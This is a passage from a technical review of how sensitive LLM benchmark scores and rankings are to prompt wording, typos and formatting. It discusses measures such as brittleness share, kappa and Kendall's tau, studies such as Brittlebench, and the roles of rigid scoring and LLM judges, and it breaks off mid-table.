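Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt variance by the total variance, which removes the floor. The resulting brittleness share can be anything from 0 to 100% at any accuracy strictly between 0 and 100%, if there are enough items and configurations. But the share can rise while the instability a user would notice falls. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and a share of 50% has a prompt variance of 0.105, while a successor with 95% accuracy and a share of 80% has a prompt variance of only 0.038.

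Even when the share and the prompt variance move in the same direction, they can move by very different amounts. At 90% accuracy, a share of 25% means a prompt variance of 0.0225. Compared with the model at 70% accuracy, the share is half as large, but the prompt variance is almost four-fifths lower.

The problem is worst near saturation. A model that gets each item right in 99% of configurations has a brittleness share of 100%, because no item is harder than any other. At 100% accuracy the share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Just below 100%, the share can depend on a few answers. If a model answers 100 items in four wordings each and makes four mistakes, the share is 0% when all four are on one item and 76% when they are on four different items.

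Romanou and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up a model's variances across all benchmarks before dividing. This gives more weight to benchmarks where accuracy is near 50%, because total variance is largest there. Suppose a model's share is 80% on a benchmark where it scores 95%, and 40% on one where it scores 60%. The simple average of the two shares is 60%, but their method gives 47%.

They also calculate a share for each benchmark by adding up the variances of all the models. They suggest that a high share may mean the benchmark is saturated, with models so similar in competence that robustness is the main thing left to distinguish them. The formula can't establish that, because it only adds up variation within each model and doesn't compare models with each other.

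An experiment with AI agents shows how much conclusions can depend on whether one uses a ratio or only its numerator. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. They recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance. This equals 1 minus the brittleness share, if that share is calculated from repeated runs instead of different wordings.

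| 26 hardest GAIA questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Variance within tasks (calculated from their figures) | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Outcome consistency (calculated) | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from GPT-5's higher intraclass correlation that it is more consistent than GPT-4o as well as more capable. But GPT-5's variance within tasks was more than double GPT-4o's. The chance that two runs of the same task disagree is twice that variance, so it was about 19% for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed so often that its results could hardly vary. GPT-5 had the higher intraclass correlation because its success depended more on which question it faced. Either measure would mislead a reader who didn't also know the models' accuracy.

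Variance between items also matters less than its place in the denominator suggests when two models are compared on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that noise from varying answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. This is a reason to report the prompt variance itself alongside any share calculated from it.

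For faults, format changes and paraphrases, Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under those conditions by its accuracy under normal conditions. This ratio makes strong agents look more robust than weak ones when both lose the same number of points. An agent that drops from 95% to 90% scores 0.95, while one that drops from 20% to 15% scores 0.75, even though the stronger agent now fails twice as often as before and the weaker one fails only about 6% more often.

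Capping the score at 1 adds a smaller distortion. If an agent's true accuracy is 60% under both conditions, the second measurement may still be 57% or 63% by chance. These give scores of 0.95 and 1 (capped from 1.05), so the average is below 1 even though the change doesn't affect the agent's accuracy.

### Correcting for chance

Researchers who compare human and machine vision met a similar problem some years earlier. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers with high accuracy agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

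$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

At 95% accuracy each, this is 90.5%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of 45 vision models, gives this example and concludes that raw agreement mostly restates accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measure error consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the expected one:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

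A kappa of 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on the same items, and 0 means that they agree no more than independent observers would. The same calculation works for one model tested with two wordings. For Model A, kappa is 1. Model B makes its mistakes on different questions under any two wordings, so its marks agree on 6 questions out of 10. The agreement expected by chance is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.6-0.68)/0.32 = -0.25$, which means that the marks agree less often than chance would predict.

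Kappa turns out to be closely related to the brittleness share. If a model has the same accuracy in all $K$ wordings, the average kappa over all pairs of wordings is

$$\bar\kappa = 1 - \frac{K}{K-1}\times\text{brittleness share}$$

With many wordings, kappa is nearly equal to 1 minus the brittleness share. Romanou and colleagues' measure therefore already corrects for chance, and kappa has the same weaknesses.

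Kappa removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but it still depends on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it does. Kappa is undefined when both observers are perfect, and it is 0 when only one is, whatever the other's accuracy. A model that scored 100% with one wording and 90% with another would therefore get a kappa of 0, even though it was marked the same on 90% of the questions. Kappa also can't be high when the two accuracies differ a lot.

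Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest drawn at random, to produce the observed agreement. At 95% accuracy, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 95%, so this near-perfect agreement is what we would expect even if half of the marks under the second wording were drawn at random.

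This extra sensitivity makes kappa imprecise. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and it was wider when accuracy was near 0 or 100%. When they added confidence intervals to published comparisons, the general gap between humans and machines remained, but many differences between individual vision models were no longer statistically significant. A benchmark with 100 items and only three mistakes per wording would give a very imprecise estimate of kappa.

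Romanou and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they checked their paraphrases. Human raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5, which makes chance-corrected agreement hard to interpret. They included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, so that the raters would use the whole scale. A tester could also add harder items to a saturated benchmark, but kappa would then depend partly on how many the tester added.

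## Do scores and rankings still change with the wording?

The case for testing robustness separately grew out of experiments in 2023 and 2024. Sadrieh (2026) reports in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompts that differed only in layout, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In a study of leaderboards, Alzahrani and colleagues found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question could also affect results.

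Larger models weren't reliably more stable. Cao and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a higher average score than the 7-billion one, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they replaced the prompt with an equivalent one. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo was more sensitive than the 1-billion one. But all these models are now obsolete, and the problem might have disappeared as models improved.

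### The Brittlebench experiment

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the main recent test of whether it has. They published it in March 2026 and revised it that October. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA), as well as GSM8K for maths and HumanEval for programming. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. They made 15 kinds of change to the prompts, in four families:

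- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words like "the"
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases of the question, which GPT-4o wrote

Some of these changes are drastic. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, which is far higher than most people's typo rate.

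To check that the altered questions still had the same answers, Romanou and colleagues gave 2,400 of them to an LLM judge, which rated 99.8% as keeping all the crucial information. The sample covered only the four word-level changes that the researchers considered most likely to damage a question. Human experts also checked a smaller sample and agreed with the judge in 94% of cases. Because the judge passed almost every question, the experts presumably thought the change had spoiled most of the other 6%. If so, spoiled questions could account for a few points of the score drops below.

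The table shows the results on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Largest drop in each family, averaged (points) | Average drop over all 15 changes (calculated) | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.58 | 1.5 | Extra spaces (6.5) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 5.13 | 4.1 | Typos (9.3) |
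| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 3.57 | 2.0 | Typos (7.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 6.63 | 2.4 | Quotation marks (16.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 4.60 | 2.3 | Typos (9.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 4.23 | 2.6 | Typos (7.5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 5.72 | 3.1 | Quotation marks (10.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 11.45 | 4.7 | Quotation marks (21.6) |

Romanou and colleagues report the larger of the two drops. They took the most harmful change from each of the four families, and the table shows the average of those four results. The worst of several results tends to reflect chance as well as real effects, so these figures overstate the effect of a typical change. The average drop over all 15 changes is between 1.5 and 4.7 points.

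Typos lowered every model's score by 4 to 9 points. Paraphrases had little effect, which is surprising because so much of the dispute is about rewording. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered scores by 1.2 points or less for every model except GPT-5, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the language more standard and the questions easier.

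Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding family each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, whether they reworded the whole question or only put spaces around the punctuation. Padding barely lowered it. It's hard to see why such different changes would have such similar effects. Another difference between the runs, such as the version of the model that OpenAI was serving, might explain this. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a prompt scored 87 to 89% on GPQA and the identical prompt scored 65% two days later, because the provider had changed how it served the model. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their data can't rule out a similar cause.

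Testing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may also make it look more sensitive to wording than it is in normal use. In Ku's law school exam experiment, changing the prompt barely affected GPT-5's score when it reasoned at length.

The changes lowered scores far more on the two benchmarks without answer options, which Romanou and colleagues ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama's from 48% to 2%. The models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their programs, which then wouldn't run. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20%, while Llama lost less than 5 points.

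### Small drops can hide many changed answers

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the systems changed their answers to 8 to 23% of the questions.

A wording that helps on one question can hurt on another. Sadrieh tested four models with many prompt templates and found that a template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the pairing of template and example.

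Unlike the average drop, the brittleness share captures changes in both directions. Romanou and colleagues put it at about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. So for a typical open-weight model, changes to the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of question. But the share depends on which changes the tester chooses, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would raise it. Theirs are already harsh, with typos in about half the words.

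The share was highest on MMLU and GPQA, at over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest saturation as the reason. On GPQA, difficulty is a more likely cause, because the nine models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged only 45%. This is consistent with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' argument. Saturation also doesn't explain why the share was lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, because ARC is closer to saturation than MMLU. The best models tested by Lunardi and colleagues scored about 94% on the harder part of ARC and only 80% on MMLU.

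### Does accuracy predict the damage?

Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". In their results, though, models with higher accuracy on the original questions tended to lose less. Across the eight models, the correlation between that accuracy and the average of the largest drops is −0.85. Much of this correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which has by far the lowest accuracy and the largest drop. Without it, the correlation is only −0.30, and seven models are too few to conclude much from a correlation that weak.

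The best evidence for their conclusion is a pair of models with almost the same accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions and Qwen3-8B scored 78.5%, but their average largest drops were 2.58 and 6.63 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the quotation marks, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and Claude's by 1.9. Without the padding family, the averages are 2.8 for Claude and 3.4 for Qwen3-8B. So Qwen3-8B had a specific weakness that its accuracy didn't reveal, rather than being generally more fragile. That weakness would matter to someone whose prompts contain a lot of stray punctuation.

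The average drop can also make weak models look robust, because a model that is already close to guessing has few points to lose. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small models and found that typos lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on MMLU by 10.6% but had no clear effect on GPQA scores. The paper suggests that GPQA is so hard that its difficulty hides the effect of the typos.

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model more robust. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on prompts with typos, missing small words and extra spaces.

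| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Drop (points) | Increase in errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 35% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning made Claude more accurate but not much more robust. It reduced the drop by 0.41 points, but it also reduced the number of errors on the original questions. Changing the questions raised the number of errors by about a third with or without reasoning.

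(Claude's accuracy is much higher here than in the main experiment. One reason may be that this analysis leaves out questions where a program couldn't find an answer in the model's reply, which suggests that scoring problems may have lowered the main results.)

### Why rankings can look both stable and unstable

A 5-point drop in every model's score doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model is best. Romanou and colleagues therefore also checked whether their changes reordered the six open-weight models. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

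Lunardi and colleagues found much more stable rankings in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged, and tested 34 models. To imitate the variety of real users, they assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark, randomly choosing the original or one of its paraphrases for every question.

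Most models scored lower on these mixtures than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did, while five showed little difference and one scored higher. These counts don't measure the size of the drops, and even a drop of less than a point would be detectable on MMLU, which has so many questions that the random choice of wordings moves a model's total by only a few tenths of a point. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training, which would make the original wording easier for them. Older benchmarks did tend to show more drops, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

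The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they measure stability. The 63% figure counts a ranking as changed if any two models swap places. A ranking of six models has five pairs of neighbours, and if each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping, at least one swap would occur in

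$$1 - 0.82^5 \approx 63\%$$

of cases. Kendall's $\tau$ is far more forgiving when there are many models. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so $\tau$ can be 0.9 even if 28 pairs have swapped. Six models form only 15 pairs, and a single swap brings $\tau$ down to 0.87. By the standard that produced the 63% figure, Lunardi and colleagues' rankings could have changed every time.

A high $\tau$ is also weak evidence that the order of the top models is stable. The 34 models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and no paraphrase is likely to move a model from one end of that range to the other, so most of the 561 pairs keep their order. But the best five models were all within 4 points of each other, and a buyer is most likely to be choosing among those. Wording can reorder models with close scores. In *MemToC* (2026), which tests what small models do when a tool contradicts what they know,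 three wordings of the prompt moved a model's score by 7 to 15 points, at least as much as most of the gaps between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came first with one wording and last with another.

The kind of change also matters, because rankings shift when a change affects some models more than others. Typos lowered the scores of all six of Romanou and colleagues' open-weight models by 7 to 9 points, so the order stayed fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Quotation marks lowered the scores by anywhere from 5 to 22 points, and the correlation fell to 0.67. For paraphrases, the only kind of change that Lunardi and colleagues made, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. With six models, two separate swaps between neighbours would produce a correlation of 0.89. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' ideas are, reports both the rank correlation and the average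 change in score for each pair of wordings, because either can be high regardless of the other.

Lunardi and colleagues also averaged out much of the effect of wording before they compared rankings. Each of their samples mixed different wordings, and they ranked the models by the median over 1,000 samples. A leaderboard that uses one wording throughout doesn't average out this effect. Their result is good evidence that the original wording gives much the same ranking as a mixture of wordings, but weaker evidence that any two single wordings would give the same ranking as each other.

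Chance can also change rankings when scores are close. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts instead of models and repeated the comparison with different random seeds. The ranking changed from seed to seed, and even in one of the more stable settings, $\tau$ was only 0.70 for a Qwen model. Since Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, some of the reordering they found may also be due to chance.

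### Tests on newer models

Tests of rewording have not kept up with new models. *Compile as Hypothesis* tested GPT-6 in November 2026 to find better prompts, not to check whether equivalent prompts give the same answers. The newest commercial model in the wording tests covered here is GPT-5.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in about 10% of the words. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high.

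Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how models split text into chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a typo breaks it into unfamiliar fragments, which lose the word's meaning and draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. In tests on smaller open-weight models, adding filler such as "um" lengthened prompts without breaking up words and did almost no harm.

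Some of the typos also changed the question, because GSM8K problems depend on numbers and a typo in a number can produce a different one. The open-weight models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved when a typo was in a number, compared with 33% when it wasn't. Changed numbers can't explain all of the losses, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning also lost 19 points on BoolQ, where the questions are about a passage of text.

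The results are hard to reconcile with Brittlebench, where Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4.3 points when about half the words had typos, and reasoning helped slightly. One difference is that Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations. The finding that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile is also uncertain, because the two drops it compares differ by 5 points and were measured on only 400 questions.

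In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects for eight open-weight models. They rewrote each problem in about 20 ways, for example by changing the names or retelling it from a farmer's point of view. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but solved every version of only 38.2% of them. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one version was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in all versions. Part of that gap comes from the large number of versions.

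On GSM8K, 41% of Phi-4's correct answers stayed correct in every rewrite of the problem, compared with 6% for Mistral-7B, which scored 48.4% on the original problems. By this measure, the stronger model was much more robust. Thakur and colleagues instead conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording, because strong models lose far more answers than they gain when the wording changes. Comparing losses with gains is less fair to strong models, because a model that scores 93% can lose 93 points but gain at most 7, which largely explains the pattern.

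Models with similar accuracy could still differ in consistency. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B scored 87.6% and 86.2% on the original GSM8K problems, but Qwen solved 27.6% of the problems in every version and Granite only 15.2%.

A language model screened the rewrites, but nobody checked them by hand. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under the most damaging type of rewrite, which turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, about the thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which would have been the right answer if the rewrite had left out the measurements.

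## Does the instability lie in the model or in the scoring?

All of these experiments need a way to decide which replies count as correct. If a new prompt leads a model to give the same answer in a different form, a strict scorer may mark it wrong. The model then looks brittle even though its answer hasn't changed.

### Three ways to score an answer

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow a prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the method that takes the least compute is to calculate the probability of each option and treat the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

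In the second method, the model writes a reply and a simple program compares it with the answer key. Exact match accepts a reply only if its text is identical to the key, though it usually ignores capitalization and extra spaces. Other programs look for a pattern, such as a letter after the words "The answer is", or count how many words the reply shares with the key.

In the third method, an LLM judge compares the reply with the correct answer by meaning rather than by form.

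Suppose the key says "50 years", and a model replies "50 years" to one prompt and "Fifty years" to another. Exact match marks the first reply right and the second wrong. A program that counts shared words gives the second reply half marks. An LLM judge should accept both. But strict marking is sometimes fair, because "Fifty years" is a real failure if the reply goes to another program that needs a number.

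### What changes with a more flexible scorer

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and no randomness in the models' word choice. Four models were small and open-weight, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team scored the results with a conventional rigid method where one existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

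The biggest change was on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

Guessing among four options would produce an accuracy of 25%, so with some templates the probabilities probably didn't reflect the model's answer at all. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them. If Gemma-2 had scored 25% with those four and 90% with the other eight, the standard deviation would have been about 0.31, close to the real figure. Other templates ask for a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "The", so the probabilities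 of the options as the next piece of text may be a poor guide to which one it would choose.

Hua and colleagues also ranked the models for each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the order never changed. To check the judge, they had three students mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The last column of the table shows how often the students' majority mark was the same for every template.

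| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
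| SimpleQA | 7 | none | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH shows that a judge isn't always necessary. Its rule-based scorer simplifies two mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form. The rankings were just as stable with this scorer as with the judge.

The same thing happened with older models. When Hua and colleagues switched to a judge, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.14 to 0.02. Many early studies of prompt sensitivity used rigid scoring, so some of the instability they reported may have come from the scoring rather than the models.

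### Stable averages, changing marks

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may come more from how testers score answers than from the models themselves. This is reasonable for average scores, but marks on individual questions were less stable. Across the six benchmarks, 27% of questions got different marks under different templates. On GPQA, almost half did.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved between templates, yet the students' marks changed on 14% of the sampled questions. On MATH, the ranking of the models was very stable, but GPT-4.1-mini's marks changed on 32% of the questions. (The templates for MATH also used different solved examples, so this isn't purely an effect of wording.)

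Some of the changes could be marking errors, since one mistake among 12 marks is enough to make a question look unstable. Such errors are most likely on NarrativeQA, where the students disagreed most, and much less likely on ARC-Challenge, where they agreed almost perfectly. The low figure for GPQA fits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' argument that answers are least stable on hard tasks.

The templates changed the instructions and the layout of the options, but not the wording of the questions. Hua and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether better scoring would remove the effects of typos or reworded questions.

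### When the benchmark uses the wrong words

Another weakness of comparing probabilities is that the result depends on the wording of the options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model and a question about ecological relationships. The model gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a probability of about 1.5% and "mutualism" about 2.7%, so the scorer marked it wrong. But it gave about 61% to "parasitism", another name for the correct relationship.

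To separate the effects of knowledge and wording, Janeiro and colleagues trained two small English models on the same web documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back into English. The two models should have learned nearly the same information, apart from anything lost in translation. But on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the model trained on the original text scored 44.5% and the other scored 40.1%.

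Janeiro and colleagues then applied a method they call ParaEval, which writes up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores each option by its most probable wording. The second model now scored 1.3 points higher than the first on HellaSwag. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. Much of the original difference between the models therefore seems to have come from the wording of the options.

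Larger models are sensitive to this wording too. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct options, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 66.2% to 72.4%. That comparison favoured the right answer, because the wrong options kept their original wording. When every option had paraphrases, accuracy was 66.5%, almost the same as with the original wording.

The average score can also stay nearly steady while many individual answers change. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval changed 102 of a small English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, about a tenth of the questions in total, but the overall score fell by only 1.9 points. The model had apparently gotten some of its original answers right because the wrong options were awkwardly worded and easy to reject.

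ParaEval uses the best wording of each option, so it measures whether the model knows the answer in at least one form. This makes comparisons of knowledge fairer but hides how much a model's answers depend on wording, so ParaEval can't replace a robustness test. Janeiro and colleagues point out that averaging over the paraphrases would instead measure whether the model is robust to all of them.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

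Changing an LLM judge's prompt can change the scores it gives. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took judging prompts from established evaluation methods and produced four paraphrases of each. Human annotators generally agreed that the versions described the same task.

When judges marked the same answers repeatedly with an identical prompt, their agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40. People who followed the same reworded instructions scored 0.80, so the rewording affected the judges much more than it affected people.

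Rewording the judging prompt could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues used five versions of the prompt to rank four models on several tasks. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading comprehension questions, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between rankings was only 0.18. Four models form six pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.18 means that two or three pairs typically changed order between versions. Qwen3.6-Plus came first with one version and last with another. On one of the dialogue tasks, the order never changed. The study used only 100 samples per task, and the differences between models may have been small enough for slight changes in marking to reorder them.

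The SQuAD result doesn't apply directly to Hua and colleagues' experiment. The SQuAD judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, so a slight tendency to give 4 instead of 5 could affect the ranking. Hua and colleagues' judge had the simpler task of deciding whether a reply matched the correct answer. Its decisions agreed closely with the students' marks overall (kappa 0.92), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67). Hua and colleagues used the same judging prompt for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so changes in the judge's instructions can't explain differences between templates.

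The choice of judge still made some difference. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across templates. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini's answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Most of the instability in Gemini's self-judged scores seems to have come from the judging.

### Scoring in the two main experiments

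The main experiment on each side of the dispute scored the models' answers without an LLM judge, so both may have overestimated how inconsistent the models were.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues scored answers by exact match, which makes no allowance for punctuation or extra words. Their output consistency measure also compares text, so it would count "B" and "B." as different answers. This can make a stable model look inconsistent, but it can't make different answers look the same. The models' real consistency is therefore at least as high as reported, which supports the claim that models are stable on tasks they have mastered.

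Exact-match scoring may also have strengthened the correlation between accuracy and consistency. A reply with an extra full stop counts as both an error and a change of answer, so a model that often makes such slips will score lower on both measures.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their accuracies against published scores, which limits how many correct answers exact match could have rejected. But even a few rejections can have a large effect across 24 configurations. Imagine a model that always chooses the right answer but breaks the required format at random in 2% of its replies. Its accuracy would be 98%, but the share of questions with 24 matching replies would be about

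$$0.98^{24} \approx 62\%$$

A comparison with published scores wouldn't reliably detect a 2-point loss. In one comparison, the three Llama models scored 4 or 5 points below their published MMLU figures, although sampling only 100 questions could also explain that. Formatting slips might even account for some of the 22-point gap in consistency between the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ. If so, part of the gap would reflect how well the models follow formatting instructions rather than how stable their answers are.

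Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely on multiple-choice questions but told them to put the letter of their final answer inside a special tag. A program read only the text inside the tag, so a model that chose the right option but left out the tag would get no credit.

Some of the scores suggest that this happened often. When the prompt included solved examples, adding quotation marks at each end lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the program could read. Without solved examples, the quotation marks lowered its score to 22%, also below chance. That drop is the largest in the main results, and it may have occurred because the model stopped following the format rather than because it lost the ability to answer the questions.

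Scoring may matter for stronger models too. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 5.1 points under these three changes in the main experiment, but 2.8 points in the separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, when it answered without such reasoning. That analysis left out unreadable replies, which may explain part of the difference. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the main experiment gave each benchmark equal weight while the separate analysis pooled the questions.

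More flexible scoring wouldn't remove every failure. When models copied stray spaces into their HumanEval programs, the programs didn't work, so a judge would have been wrong to accept them. Testers could distinguish real failures from scoring problems by reporting three results for each prompt: correct answers, wrong answers and replies that the scorer couldn't read. A rise in unreadable replies would point to a format problem that a clearer instruction or a better scorer might fix. A rise in readable wrong answers would be much stronger evidence that the change of prompt affected the model's choice of answer.

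## Are models robust on tasks they have mastered?

If robustness comes with competence, models should be most robust on benchmarks where they score near the maximum. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found some inconsistency even on IMDB, where every model scored at least 95%, but they changed only the text around each film review. Other researchers have reworded the questions themselves or rearranged the scene in front of a simulated robot.

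### School maths in other words

Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models, with random word choice switched off. The best models score about 95% on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems). The other two, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, are sets of factual questions that models have not mastered, and GPT-4.1 scored only 38% and 76% on them, respectively. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, an average of about eight for each GSM8K problem. The team discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then checked the rest for changes of meaning.

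The paper's highest figures come from weak models. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, up to 23% of questions were marked differently when the mark was based on the majority of the paraphrases, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. For GPT-4.1, the mark changed on only 3% of GSM8K problems.

The six models that scored 93 to 95% on the original GSM8K problems still lost 4 to 6 points on average across the paraphrases. GPT-4.1's error rate, for example, rose from 6% to about 10%. If each problem had been graded by a model's majority answer across the wordings, these models would have lost less than 2 points. So most of the extra mistakes came from a model failing one or two wordings of a problem that it otherwise solved.

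The table shows three of the strongest models. Best-case accuracy is the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GSM8K | 94.9% | 89.6% | 70.0% | 96.6% |
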